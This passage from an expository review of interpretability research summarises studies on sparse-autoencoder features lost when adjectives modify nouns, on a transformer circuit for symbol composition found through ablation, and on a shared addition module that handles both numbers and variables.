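Ma and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and varied the features, whereas Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) varied the prompt in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. If features work like a list of properties, "yellow shovel" should activate the features for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". To test this, they took 200 nouns, each with five compatible adjectives, added the adjectives one at a time, and recorded which features were active on the noun.

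Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the features active for the bare noun switched off when adjectives were added. The share grew with more adjectives and was often larger in later layers. The broad pattern held across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs do not inevitably lose these features, because sufficiently wide ones kept the expected features on artificial data built by adding known directions.

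A barely active feature counts the same as a strong one, which probably makes the change look more drastic than it is. Many of the lost features had also been active earlier in the computation, including about 60 per cent of those in the middle layers of the smallest model. About 80 per cent of these had fallen to near their activation threshold on the noun itself, and few had become strongly negative. The network may therefore have used the information before it faded from the layer under study.

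Another possible explanation is absorption, in which a specific feature, such as one for yellow tools, replaces a general one for tools. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because SAEs designed to reduce absorption showed similar losses. Whatever the cause, the features active for "shovel" do not reliably predict those active for "yellow shovel", so it is risky to explain how a model represents a combined concept by joining explanations of the concept's parts.

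Bolik and colleagues' finding is separate from the common complaint that different SAEs learn different features, because SAEs can consistently learn the same feature even if it switches off when an adjective appears. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports that features are more stable across SAEs than many researchers expected. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 features.

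### A circuit that combines symbols

Ablation can also help to trace a circuit, the set of components that produces a behaviour and the steps by which they do it. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025), in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*, did this for a small transformer trained on tasks like those in Lake and Baroni's work on meta-learning. Each problem gives the meanings of some symbols, worked examples of some functions, and a question. For instance:

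- Question: B S A
- Meanings: A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- Worked example: A S D = pink red

The example shows that S swaps its two arguments, so the answer is "red blue". The transformer has an encoder, which reads the problem, and a decoder, which writes the answer. Tang and colleagues found that its attention heads work as follows:

1. An encoder head gives each symbol in the list of meanings a label for its position in the question. A gets "third" and B gets "first".
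2. Another encoder head copies these labels from the symbols to their colours, so red has "third" and blue has "first".
3. Two more heads label the colours in the worked example by where their symbols stand on its left-hand side. Pink gets "third", because D is third in "A S D", and red gets "first".
4. To write the first word, a decoder head reads the first colour in the example's answer, which is pink, and picks up the label "third".
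5. The output head attends to the colour with the matching label from step 2, which is red, and writes it. For the second word, steps 4 and 5 repeat with the label "first", which gives blue.

These steps work for any function that rearranges or repeats its arguments, not just swapping, and for any colours. The position labels correspond to Smolensky's roles, and the colours to his fillers. The transformer got 98 per cent of 2,000 new problems right. Only the full set of meanings and functions in each problem had to be new, so individual ones could recur from training.

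Tang and colleagues used two kinds of ablation to find the heads. In the first, they replaced the outputs of all heads but one with their averages, to test whether the remaining head is sufficient. This test can fail when several heads each supply part of the information. In the second, they replaced only one head's output, to test whether that head is necessary, but duplicate heads can hide its importance. Step 3 needed the second kind because one head supplies the position of the colour's symbol and the other supplies the position of the function. Removing either head disrupted the labels.

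Tang and colleagues then tested the account by swapping the positions of A and B in the input to the head in step 1, while holding the decoder's side of the match fixed. If the output head works by matching labels, it should now attend to blue instead of red, and it did. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, which almost any damage could cause, because the head attended to the specific wrong colour that label matching implies. However, the swap did not fully change the words that the transformer wrote, since other heads do similar jobs. The test confirms how the main output head selects a colour, but not that the whole answer depends on this one route.

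### One addition module for numbers and variables

Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, found the kind of reuse that Csordás and colleagues had looked for. They trained a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, b + 19", with sums that wrap around at 59, so that 30 + 40 gives 11. They left about 30 per cent of number pairs out of training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, c + 3 with c = 1 was missing too. The network got 99.4 per cent of the held-out cases right.

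Attention finds the number assigned to each variable and passes it to a later block of units (the MLP), which does the addition. The MLP's input was almost the same whether a sum contained numbers or variables with those values, so one addition module handles both. Exoo and colleagues also ran the MLP without the attention step that normally selects the numbers. They gave it the sum of the vectors for two numbers, and it was right for 99.94 per cent of all pairs.

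This shows that the module is sufficient for addition. The researchers did not remove it to test whether it is necessary, but linear probes could decode the answer only after this block. The network has no other block of this kind, so a duplicate of the module is unlikely.

The detailed analysis covers a single training run. The addition module was in place after about 5,000 training steps, but until about step 14,500 the network still failed when one particular variable appeared in a position that training had left out. The network attended too weakly to that variable, so its value did not reach the module. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected gaps like this in networks that store each combination separately, but this network had a reusable module that it had not yet learned to supply with every input.
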